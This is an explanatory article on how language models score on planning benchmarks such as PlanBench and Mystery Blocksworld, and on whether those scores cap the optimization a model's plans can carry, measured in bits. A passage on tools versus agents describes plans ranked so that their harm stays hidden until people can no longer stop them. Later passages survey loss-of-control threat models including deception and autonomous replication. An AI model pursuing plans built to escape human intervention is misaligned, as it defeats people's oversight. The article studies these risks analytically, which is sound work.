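# Language models' measured planning ability and the optimization their plans can carry

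## What does it mean to say that planning skill limits what a plan can achieve?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. For decades its main tools were specialised search programs. In 2022 researchers began testing large language models on the same planning problems. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The early models failed most of the tests, but later ones have done much better.

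These results bear on a debate about AI risk. A system that only writes text can still write a plan for a person or another program to carry out. A good enough plan brings about things that would hardly ever happen by chance, such as a working vaccine or a break-in at a well-guarded bank. If language models plan badly, it seems that their plans cannot change the world much, for good or ill. According to this "ceiling argument", a model's measured planning ability sets an upper limit on what its plans can achieve.

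### Planning tasks and valid plans

A planning task consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has conditions, which must hold before it is taken, and effects, the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's conditions hold when it is taken and the final state meets the goal.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a task as ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and G the set of states that satisfy the goal. The function γ takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and it is undefined if the action's conditions are not met. A plan a₁, …, a_T produces a chain of states, with s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂) and so on. The plan is executable if γ is defined at every step, and valid if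 s_T is also in G.

In this idealised world, the description of the starting state is complete, actions always do what their descriptions say, and nothing changes unless an action changes it. Researchers call such tasks classical planning problems. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) chose them for *PlanBench*, an early test suite for language models, as the most basic form of planning.

Planning problems are usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, as two files. The domain file lists the kinds of objects, the relations that can hold between them, and the available actions. The task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give the example of a delivery domain in which trucks drive between connected cities. In one such task, a truck and a package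 might start in Paris, with the goal of getting the package to London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

A classical planner, such as LAMA or Fast Downward, is a search program that reads the two files and looks for a plan. It doesn't use the meanings of the names in the files, so replacing "truck" and "drive" with random strings throughout leaves its problem unchanged. A language model, however, loses the hints those words gave. Researchers build obfuscated tasks this way to see how much of a model's success comes from the structure of the problem and how much from familiar vocabulary.

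A checker is a program or person outside the model that decides whether a plan is valid. A sound checker, such as the standard program VAL, never passes an invalid plan. Checking a plan is easier than finding one because the checker only has to follow one path, while a planner has to choose among many, and the number of paths grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Three blocks on a table can be arranged into towers in 13 different ways, and ten blocks in almost 59 million.

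### A worked example with three blocks

The standard teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) includes its full PDDL text. Blocksworld has four actions, and a block counts as clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Conditions | What becomes true | What stops being true |
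|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty |

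Suppose blocks A, B and C all stand on the table, with nothing on top of them and the hand empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

1. Pick up B. It is clear and on the table, and the hand is empty, so the conditions hold. The hand now holds B.
2. Stack B on C. The hand holds B and C is clear. B now sits on C, and C is no longer clear.
3. Pick up A. It is clear and on the table, and the hand is empty again.
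4. Stack A on B. Nothing is on B, so the action goes through, and both parts of the goal hold.

No shorter plan exists. A and B must both leave the table, and each needs one pick-up and one stack.

Following the goal in the order most people would read it, with A on B first, gives this plan: pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. The plan is invalid. The hand can only pick up a clear block, and after two actions A is on top of B, so doing the first half of the goal has blocked the second half. A checker follows the plan to the third action, stops there and reports that B is not clear.

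A plan can also fail without any illegal move. If a model's plan is to pick up B, stack it on C, and stop, every action is legal, but the goal is unmet because A is still on the table. PlanBench distinguishes these two failures. Its plan-verification test requires the model to name either the first action that cannot be carried out and one of its unmet preconditions, or a part of the goal that the plan does not achieve.

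Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and a co-author of PlanBench, thinks many claims about language models go wrong on this point. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he distinguished two things that planning requires. The first is knowledge of the domain, which covers what actions exist, what they need and what they do. The second is the ability to assemble that knowledge into a sequence that will run, without the parts of the goal interfering with each other. A model that has plenty of domain knowledge but lacks this ability can write a "wedding plan" that reads well, and nobody notices the problem because nobody executes the text literally.

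Finding a valid plan is different from finding a shortest one. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up always gives a valid plan, but it often wastes moves. PlanBench includes a case in which GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, first took a block off another for no reason and needed six actions where four would do. The plan still counted as correct because the test was for validity. Corrêa and colleagues also accept any valid plan, and they describe the search for a shortest one as a fundamentally harder problem. Showing that a plan is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter plan, which a checker that reads only the given plan cannot do. A high score on tests that accept any valid plan is therefore weak evidence that a model's plans are efficient.

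### Planner and executor

The planner, which writes a plan, can be separate from the executor, the system or person that acts on it. A navigation app plans a route, for example, and a driver follows it. Many systems that use language models also divide the work, with one model breaking a job into steps and another clicking the buttons or running the code. *CoDA* (2025) describes this split as increasingly common for long tasks. In *Planner Matters!*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the work between a planner, an actor and a memory manager. They found that the planner's quality mattered most and that a much smaller model could do the acting.

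The planner doesn't have to finish before the executor starts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language model systems for long tasks, describes a range of designs, including systems that commit to a full plan before acting and systems that plan one step, look at the result and plan again. The survey found that the choice of design depends on how uncertain the surroundings are, not on how sophisticated the model is. In principle, acting before the plan is complete is never a handicap. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this for their test because, given a large enough budget of calls, an agent can always read the task, write out the whole plan as an offline planner would, and then follow it.

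*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that the plan may suit the task poorly, or the executor may depart from a good plan. But the executor can also make up for the planner's mistakes. A child given the invalid block plan above will see that A is in the way, lift it off, and build the tower. The checker was right to reject the plan, because it tests whether a plan works when followed literally. Real executors, human or not, often do more than follow a plan literally. So what a plan achieves depends partly on who carries it out, which a test of the planner alone doesn't measure.

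The split also explains why some writers on AI risk worry about plans even when the planner has no aims of its own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that AI could be built as a "tool" rather than an "agent", with the safeguard being a person who decides whether to act on its output. His example was Google Maps. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* quotes him as saying that it works out information and displays it, and that the user is free to follow or discard it.

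*Tools versus agents* argues that the safeguard is weaker than it looks. Suppose a tool ranks plans by how well they would achieve the goal once somebody starts carrying them out. A plan that would do something terrible halfway through would rank low if people would notice and stop it before it met the goal. The top-ranked plans are the ones that people would not stop, including plans whose harm stays hidden until it is too late. This follows from how the plans are ranked and requires no malice. Rob Bensinger takes a related view in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, where he attributes the danger to action sequences that push the world toward a sufficiently hard-to-reach state, rather than to anything special about "agents".

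The argument about tools assumes that the tool is good enough to foresee when people would step in. A system that cannot foresee that block B will be stuck under block A is not going to predict the reactions of a government, so measurements of planning skill are relevant to the argument.

### The ceiling argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Danger of this kind needs plans that reach outcomes which are hard to reach.
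2. Writing such plans needs planning skill.
3. Tests show how much planning skill language models have.
4. So the test results limit how much danger of this kind the models' plans can carry.

The argument combines two literatures. Its first step comes from writing on AI risk, and its third from planning research, which mostly doesn't address catastrophe. Several authors have come close to making the full argument, each in a different way.

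After GPT-4's scores collapsed on obfuscated tasks, Kambhampati and his colleagues remarked that anyone could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem. The remark comes close to the claim that planning skill limits what a plan can achieve, but Kambhampati called it tongue-in-cheek. The column goes on to make a serious point about what the models can and cannot do, but it draws no conclusion about safety.

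The University of Bath's press release *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) argues, as the ceiling argument does, from missing ability to missing danger, but its evidence concerns where abilities come from rather than scores on planning tasks. Researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt ran thousands of experiments on whether models acquire abilities that nobody trained into them. They concluded that a model's apparent new skills come from following examples in the prompt, together with memory and fluency. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, said the experiments showed that the fear of larger models acquiring "hazardous abilities including reasoning and planning" was unfounded. His *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025) repeats the conclusion but allows that a completely different technology might pose an existential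 risk.

In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, Walid Saba of Northeastern University gives a third argument for the same conclusion. He argues that an entity that wants to do harm must make a plan with subgoals, and must know that it has achieved the first subgoal before moving to the second. That requires telling what is true from what is not, which in his view language models cannot do, so they are harmless on their own. Even if that is true of language models, the argument assumes that a single system does everything. A separate executor that can see the table can report that block B is now on block C, and the planner can rely on that report.

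The four steps can be true or false separately, and different evidence bears on each. The claim that danger requires hard-to-reach outcomes is partly a matter of definition. It excludes harms that take no clever plan, such as a flood of fake news, which Tayyar Madabushi regards as the real problem. Making the claim precise requires a measure of how hard an outcome is to reach, and the natural measure counts bits relative to a baseline of what would have happened without the plan.

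Such plans plausibly need planning skill, but the skill may not have to be in the model. A checker can reject a model's bad plans, a classical planner can do the searching, and a human expert can fix the weak step. Experiments that pair models with outside programs are therefore relevant to step 2. So is Kambhampati's account of what models do, which he calls approximate retrieval: finding and adapting something close to the answer in a vast memory of text. He intends this description to deflate the claim that models plan, and it does, but it also adds to the concern about danger, because a powerful plan achieves just as much if the model recalled it as if the model worked it out from scratch.

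The step from test results to models' planning skill has the most data behind it, but the results have changed. The first results on block-stacking and travel tasks supported a low estimate of that skill. Later, developers trained reasoning models to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Corrêa and colleagues found that one of these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved more tasks than the winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition. An argument that still uses language models' 2023 scores therefore sets a limit that newer models have exceeded. It is also unclear whether stacking blocks measures the relevant skill, since real projects rarely come with a complete list of actions and their effects.

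Even accurate planning scores do not directly establish a limit on what a plan can achieve. A score is an average over a set of tasks under fixed conditions, whereas a limit applies to the best plan that a model could contribute to, in any arrangement. A limit inferred from current models may also not hold for more capable ones. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and autonomous replication. They judged that none of the studies could support strong conclusions about behaviour outside the test setting, and that weak evidence at one level of capability does not limit what may appear at a higher one. The eight properties they considered do not include scores on planning tasks, so their conclusions apply to planning only by analogy, but it is hard to see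 why planning would be an exception.

It is still reasonable to think that present systems lack the capabilities needed for a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists autonomous action and planning among the capabilities that could undermine human control, and concludes that current capabilities are still insufficient for a loss of control. That conclusion is about current systems and covers persuasion, hacking and the ability to evade oversight as well as planning. Planning scores play at most a small part in it.

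## How can the optimization in a plan be measured?

The ceiling argument begins with outcomes that are hard to reach, so it needs a way to measure that difficulty. The usual starting point is a proposal that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, introduces in *Optimization* (2008) with the example of a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange a Corolla's atoms, almost none gives a vehicle that runs, and fewer still give one as good as the Corolla, so its designers had to find one of a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. Yudkowsky thinks planning is similar, and compares the number of legal chess moves with the number of winning ones.

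Yudkowsky also writes in the post that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future toward what it prefers could neither harm nor benefit humanity much. This is close to the first step of the ceiling argument.

### Counting the outcomes

To apply the measure, rank all possible outcomes from worst to best. Count the ones at least as good as the outcome reached, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take minus the logarithm to base 2:

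bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

If a plan reaches the second best of eight outcomes, 2/8 of the outcomes are at least as good, which corresponds to 2 bits of optimization. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit, so a fraction of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits.

Blocks are a convenient test case because every outcome can be counted. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways: six orders of a single tower, six ways to stand a tower of two beside a lone block, and one with all three on the table. If the goal is one exact arrangement, such as A on B on C, the target is 1/13 of the space, or 3.7 bits. A looser goal, such as A on B with C anywhere, holds in three of the 13 arrangements, or 2.1 bits.

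The number of bits grows quickly with the number of blocks. Arranging blocks into towers is the same problem as splitting a set of items into ordered lists, and *Number of "sets of lists"*, an entry in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives 501 ways to do this with five items. Reaching one exact arrangement of five blocks therefore amounts to 9.0 bits of optimization. Ten blocks give 25.8 bits, and 100 blocks give about 546, equivalent to a one in 10¹⁶⁴ chance of picking the arrangement at random.

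### Choosing the baseline

By that last number, a program that can put 100 blocks into any requested arrangement is an extremely powerful optimizer, even though the job takes only a simple two-step rule, which is to put every block on the table and then rebuild. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, show that this takes at most two moves per block, and that the time needed to write out the plan grows only in proportion to the size of the task. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018), which describes a collection of block images for training AI systems, gives the whole method in one sentence. A correct plan from a language model adds nothing for someone who knows the rule, because they can reach the goal without it.

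The number of bits therefore depends on the comparison as well as on the plan. The four-step plan for building A on B on C from three loose blocks shows how much:

| What happens without the plan | Chance of reaching the goal | Bits the plan adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the blocks | 0 | No finite number |
| Somebody takes four legal actions at random | 1/36 | 5.2 |
| Somebody picks one of the 13 arrangements at random | 1/13 | 3.7 |
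| Somebody follows the two-step rule | 1 | 0 |

The 1/36 comes from following the plan step by step. The hand could first pick up any of three blocks. Once it held B, it could put B back on the table or stack it on A or on C. After that, the hand has two legal actions at each of the last two steps, so the chance is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2.

Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post from October 2008. He explains the number as a degree of surprise, meaning how improbable the result would be without an optimization process. He adds that people don't judge solutions this way. They take a basic level of intelligence for granted, so a solution that comes to mind easily seems probable and earns little credit, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. And when people can see a short program that would produce a whole batch of solutions, they give the batch no more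 credit than they would give for writing the program. The rule for stacking blocks is one such program.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the plain count of outcomes with a default distribution, which is the probabilities one would assign to the outcomes if nobody acted, or if somebody took some standard action. The number of bits then measures how unlikely an outcome at least as good as the one achieved was under that distribution. One commenter under the post objected that finding the right default distribution is more or less the entire problem. For example, the measure can reflect that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert only if the default distribution does.

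For a plan that one system writes and another carries out, there is at least a natural default: the same executor, in the same place, without the plan. If the outcome has probability p₀ without the plan and p with it, the plan carries

bits = log₂ (p ÷ p₀)

The result can be negative. If an executor knows the two-step rule but follows a plan that works only half the time, the result is minus one bit.

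Test designers can make the simple rule harder to use. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) restricts the table to a fixed number of positions, each holding one stack, so there may not be room to put every block directly on the table. Gupta and Nau had already looked at limited tables. A planner needs a different method when space is limited, but finding some valid plan is still easy. A baseline that uses this method is slightly longer but just as strong.

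Requiring the shortest plan changes the problem much more. Gupta and Nau prove that finding one is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. One of their examples shows the difficulty. A stands on B, which stands on C, and D stands on E. The goal is one tower with A on E on B, and another with D on C. A can't go onto E until D has moved off it, and D can't go onto C until A and B have moved off it, so either A or D must first go to the table. Starting with A leads to a plan of five moves, and starting with D leads to one of six, which is also what the two-step rule needs. Large tasks contain many such deadlocks, and one move can resolve several at once, so the planner has to search for the best combination. But the extra bits count only if the goal includes being quick. If any plan that builds the towers will do, an executor with the rule can reach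 the goal without them.

### Value and effort

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, raised a different complaint in 2012. In *How to measure optimisation power*, he points out that the number measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might produce a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he writes that such an AI is "not one to fear."

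A commenter replied that this is due to the problem being solved, not a flaw in the measure. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply seems right, but Armstrong's point still matters for arguments about danger. Bits measure how much more likely a plan makes an outcome, so an estimate of expected harm must account separately for how bad that outcome is.

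*Towards Measures of Optimisation* goes through several attempts to build value into the measure itself using a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. This is difficult because only ratios of differences between these numbers are meaningful. Adding a constant to all the numbers, or doubling them all, leaves the preferences they describe the same, so it shouldn't change the amount of optimization.

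One proposal avoids this problem by measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome's. It then calculates what share of the default expected utility, above that minimum, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. If four equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best supplies 3/6 of the total, so reaching it counts as 1 bit. But the measure is not much use, because it changes when an impossible outcome is added. Including a disaster worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening lowers the share to 1,003/4,006, and the same achievement then counts as almost 2 bits.

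John Wentworth's approach turns the utility function into a probability distribution and measures how closely the results match it. The post shows that this is equivalent to measuring expected utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the "bits". It concludes that "The search continues." Yudkowsky's original measure avoids these problems because it uses only the ranking of outcomes, but it ignores how much better one outcome is than another.

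The comments on Armstrong's post also include the objection that matters most for planning tests, which is that two problems can count as the same number of bits even though one is much harder to solve. Suppose one task is to find the number that gives a required total when added to a given number, and another is to find settings for a list of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. If the first answer has 1,000 binary digits and the second problem has 1,000 variables and a single solution, a random guess has the same chance of solving either, so both count as 1,000 bits. A pocket calculator's method solves the first. No known method is always fast for problems like the second, and a machine that could reliably solve them would be enormously more capable.

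Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had made the same point more generally in a comment on *Optimization*. Even a tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the best point, but a larger target in a smaller space may be nearly impossible to find if the structure is misleading.

Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power, the ability to shape the world, from intelligence, the ability to do so efficiently. He suggests measuring intelligence by dividing the optimization by the resources used. The terms are still unsettled, and Dovetail, a group that studies optimization, reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time. Yudkowsky's distinction is the right one for the ceiling argument, and it weakens that argument because a planning test mostly gives evidence about how a model finds plans.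 A plan that makes a disaster a million times more likely does so whether it took a second of arithmetic or a year of search to find.

### How many bits can steps, scores and choices supply?

Three limits follow from the definition by simple arithmetic. None of them comes from the posts above, and each depends on assumptions that may not hold in real projects.

Plan length comes first. Suppose a plan has L steps and each step is a choice among b options. That makes b^L possible sequences, and an executor who chooses at random will hit on the plan's own sequence with a probability of 1 in b^L. So following the plan can multiply the chance of success by b^L at most, which is

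L × log₂ b bits.

The four-step block plan never involves more than three options at a time, so the limit is 4 × log₂ 3, or 6.3 bits, and the table above gives an actual figure of 5.2 against random actions. The limit can also be much higher than the actual figure. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a disc on a smaller one. Ten discs take 1,023 moves with at most three options each, so the limit is about 1,600 bits. But the discs have only 59,049 legal arrangements, so the chance of picking the right one at random is 1 in 59,049, which corresponds to 15.8 bits. A plan for a corridor with a single way forward carries no bits, however long the corridor, and puzzles like that are among the tests that reasoning models fail.

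The formula's result also depends on how detailed the plan is. "Hire a chemist" is one step, but it leaves dozens of choices to the executor. If the executor makes those choices well, part of the optimization comes from the executor.

If a model succeeds on a fraction p of tasks and the baseline succeeds on p₀, the improvement is log₂(p/p₀) bits. On one block-stacking test, an earlier model scored 34.6% and a later one scored 97.8%. The later model was 2.8 times as likely to succeed, which is an improvement of 1.5 bits, and a perfect score would have added only another 0.03 bits. A model that goes from 0.1% to 3% on a very hard test improves by 4.9 bits, although its gain would look much smaller on a chart of percentages.

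The size of the task accounts for nearly all the bits. If each task asked for one exact arrangement of five blocks, the weaker model would score 7.4 bits and the stronger one 8.9, relative to picking arrangements at random. With 100 blocks and the same two success rates, both would score above 540 bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the bits over an action's possible results, whereas the formula here takes the logarithm of the overall chance of success. Averaging counts failures as zero and changes the five-block figures to 3.1 and 8.8 bits, a gain of 5.7. The ratio of the chances suits the ceiling argument better because that argument is about how much likelier an outcome becomes, but the 1.5-bit figure depends on this choice.

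More importantly, though, a modest gain in reliability can matter a great deal in a long project that allows no second attempts, because the gain adds up across tasks. If ten tasks must all succeed on the first attempt, and their results are independent, the weaker model completes all ten about once in 41,000 tries and the stronger one 80% of the time, a difference of 15 bits.

Often, though, second attempts are possible, which brings in the last of the limits. Suppose a model writes k candidate plans, each with a chance q of working, and somebody picks the best. The chance that at least one works cannot be more than k × q, so choosing among them multiplies the chance of success by k at most and adds at most

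log₂ k bits.

Choosing among eight candidate plans adds at most 3 bits of optimization, and choosing among a thousand adds at most 10. The real gain is usually somewhat smaller. For example, if each plan has a 1% chance of working, a hundred independent plans have a 63% chance of including one that works, which is a gain of 6.0 bits against a limit of 6.6. These figures assume that the chooser can recognise a working plan, since extra candidates don't help someone who picks at random.

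Choosing among several attempts can still make up for a lot of unreliability. With a sound checker and independent attempts, the model that scores 34.6% on single attempts would need nine tries per task to reach 97.8%. The real figure would probably be lower, since a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again. But the example shows that a single-attempt score is a poor guide to what a model can do with a checker and repeated attempts.

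Choosing among candidate plans also quickly becomes impractical, because each further bit doubles the number of candidates needed. Twenty bits take about a million plans, and no amount of computing would be enough for 546 bits. A planner that reaches a target that small either uses some of the problem's structure, as the block-stacking rule does, or searches in a way that rules out most of the possibilities without trying them.

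### What can a planning test show?

Plan length, difficulty and optimization are easy to confuse because they often rise together. They come apart in these examples, where the last column assumes an executor who already knows the best quick method and gets one attempt:

| Task | Length of the plan | Bits against a random guess | Bits against the best quick method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi with ten discs | 1,023 moves | 15.8 | 0 |
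| One exact arrangement of 100 blocks | At most 200 moves | 546 | 0 |
| Opening a lock with a six-digit code | 6 digits | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Solving a hard formula with 1,000 variables and one solution | 1,000 settings | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |

The Tower of Hanoi plan is the longest in the table, but it carries zero bits for an informed executor because the puzzle has a rule almost as short as the one for blocks. Every other move takes the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed direction, and the moves in between are forced. The shortest plan carries almost 20 bits for anyone who doesn't have the code.

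So a test score is evidence about the optimization a plan carries only when it comes with a description of the task. The goal has to be a small part of what could happen, and there must be no simple method that already reaches it. If the model has all the relevant facts, only tasks that require search meet both conditions. Ordinary block stacking has a small enough target, but a two-line rule always reaches it without search. A high score there shows that a model can keep track of conditions and effects over many steps, which is a real skill, but it doesn't show that the model's plans would help anyone who knows the rule. A low score shows that the model is unreliable at this kind of work and that following its plans would be worse than following the rule.

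The plan for opening the lock requires knowing a fact, not clever search. PlanBench and similar standard tests don't measure this kind of knowledge, because they supply all the facts and success depends on putting them together. Real plans can also carry bits in the form of facts that the executor lacks, such as a password, the name of a supplier or the temperature at which a reaction works. A model could do poorly on every test of search and still write plans that contain such facts.

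In principle, all of this can be measured directly by giving similar executors the same job, some with the model's plan and some without, and comparing their success rates. This is practical for everyday tasks but mostly impractical for the outcomes that worry people, even leaving aside the danger of the experiment. If the job succeeds once in a million attempts without the plan, estimating that baseline would take on the order of a million attempts. Yudkowsky concedes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that exact figures can't be obtained for the vast majority of real problems, and offers the measure as a standard for cruder methods to approximate. Planning tests are one of those cruder methods. They are easy to run and give exact results, largely because they use small artificial worlds whose designers have specified everything that can happen.

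## Why did early tests suggest that language models cannot plan?

In 2022, many researchers believed that language models could reason, mostly because of anecdotes. Kambhampati's group tested this belief with tasks like those in planning researchers' competitions. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved 6 of 600 block-stacking tasks. Newer models did better over the next two years, but the best of them still failed more than a third of the tasks, and nearly all of them when the researchers changed the words in the tasks. The group stated its conclusion in the title of a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. That conclusion applies at most to the models of that period, because reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, have done better.

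### How PlanBench works

A program generates PlanBench's tasks at random in PDDL, and templates turn each fact and action into an English phrase. The prompt explains the actions and their conditions, usually shows one solved example, describes the new task and ends with a marker where the plan should begin. Another program translates the model's answer back into PDDL, and VAL checks it. Earlier studies had often used everyday jobs, such as moving things around a kitchen, without giving the model a list of allowed actions. In such tests, human readers tended to accept any plan that sounded plausible.

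The main test set has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. They take between 2 and 16 steps to solve, and most need 8 or fewer. A second set, Logistics, involves moving packages by truck within cities and by plane between them.

PlanBench also asks other kinds of question about the same small worlds. Valmeekam and colleagues report these Blocksworld scores for GPT-4:

| What the model has to do | GPT-4's score |
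|---|---|
| Write any valid plan | 34.3% |
| Write a plan with the lowest possible cost | 33.0% |
| Predict the state that a given sequence of actions leads to | 31.8% |
| Judge whether a plan is valid and, if not, name a fault | 58.6% |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% |
| Extend a pattern found in an example plan to a new task | 28.2% |
| Reuse the first part of a plan shown in the prompt | 65.3% |
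| Solve the example task again with its goals in a different order | 76.8% |

Predicting a state takes no search, because the model only has to apply the listed effects in order. GPT-4 failed at this about as often as it failed at planning, so it had trouble even when it didn't have to choose between actions. It also got almost a quarter of the reordered goals wrong, even though the prompt already contained a correct answer.

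### Scores from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1

The group kept running the same 600 tasks on new models. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) collects the results up to the summer of 2024. The table also includes the older models from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*.

| Model | With one solved example | With no example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 1% | not reported |
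| BLOOM (BigScience, 2022), 250 tasks | 1.6% | not reported |
| InstructGPT-3 (OpenAI, 2022) | 6.8% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI, 2022) | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 34.3% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic, 2024) | 48.1% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | 28.3% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 47.3% | 62.6% |

GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 tasks, which is 35.0%, not the widely quoted 34.6%. A larger problem is that scores depend heavily on the prompt. Showing Llama 3.1 a solved example lowered its score by 15 points, so any single score is only a rough estimate of what a model could do.

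GPT-4 often made more than small slips. The researchers rechecked its plans under much looser rules, which ignored every action's conditions and let facts stay true once they had become true. Under these rules, a plan passed if it contained, in any order, actions that produced each part of the goal. About 39% of the plans still failed.

For comparison, the group gave 50 people one task each, with a solved example and a bonus for a valid plan. Thirty-nine (78%) succeeded, and 35 of those found a shortest plan. With so few participants, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, and Llama 3.1 scored close to the bottom of that range. The other 11 participants' failures don't show that they can't plan, because one failed attempt at a fiddly task is weak evidence of inability. For the same reason, the ordinary Blocksworld scores alone weren't strong evidence that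 language models can't plan, at least for the models of 2024.

GPT-4 did worse on Logistics, where it solved 14% of tasks with an example and 7.5% without. The group often summarised its results by saying that GPT-4 produced valid plans about 12% of the time. That figure matches a simple average over four sets of tasks, two of which are versions of Blocksworld with the names changed.

### Mystery Blocksworld

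Drew McDermott, one of the creators of PDDL, introduced renamed tasks at the 1998 International Planning Competition, to check that the competing planners did not rely on knowledge of particular domains. Kambhampati's group applied the same idea to Blocksworld and called the result Mystery Blocksworld. It replaces the names as follows:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up X | Attack X |
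| Put down X | Succumb X |
| Stack X on Y | Overcome X from Y |
| Unstack X from Y | Feast X from Y |
| X is clear | Province X |
| X is on the table | Planet X |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand holds X | Pain X |
| X is on Y | X craves Y |

The plan for building A on B on C becomes "attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B." The prompt still gives every rule in full, so it contains everything needed to solve the task. For example, attacking an object requires Province and Planet to be true for that object, and Harmony to be true. Attacking makes all three false and makes Pain true for the object.

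GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 Mystery tasks when the prompt included an example and one when it did not. When the researchers replaced the misleading words with random strings, it solved 12 with an example and none without. None of the models the group tested before reasoning models, including Llama 3.1, reached 5% on the Mystery tasks with these standard prompts, which did not ask for written-out reasoning. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all the tasks in about a quarter of a second each.

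The researchers argued that a system planning from the stated rules should do equally well whatever the names are. The models' scores fell sharply when the names changed, so their success on the ordinary version probably came from text about blocks and stacking in their training data.

The group strengthened the argument with a follow-up experiment in which the prompt included the translation back into ordinary Blocksworld. Language models are good at translating, so GPT-4 could in principle have translated the task, solved it as usual and translated the answer back. That should have brought its score close to 35%, but it reached only 10%.

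### Worked examples and extra training

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether models could plan if they were shown how. It used chain-of-thought prompts, which include examples with the intermediate reasoning written out, in the hope that the model will pick up the method. The test set was 261 very easy block-stacking tasks. Every block starts on the table, and the goal is a single tower, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The worked examples used towers of 2 or 3 blocks, and the test towers had 3 to 20.

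| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that explain why each action is allowed | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of the general rule: unstack everything, then rebuild | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of building one tower from loose blocks | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

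Stechly and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts help only when they closely match the problem. Their results are slightly more favorable to the models than that. A prompt with a general rule that works for every Blocksworld task helped GPT-4 almost as much as the narrow prompt did, and helped Claude 3 Opus more. The two prompts that worked both spelled out a procedure to copy, while the prompt that only explained what makes a plan correct did little or nothing.

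The stronger evidence is that accuracy fell steeply, whichever prompt was used, once the towers were taller than those in the examples. Someone who understands how to build a tower of three blocks can build one of ten, so the models had apparently not learned the procedure in a form they could extend.

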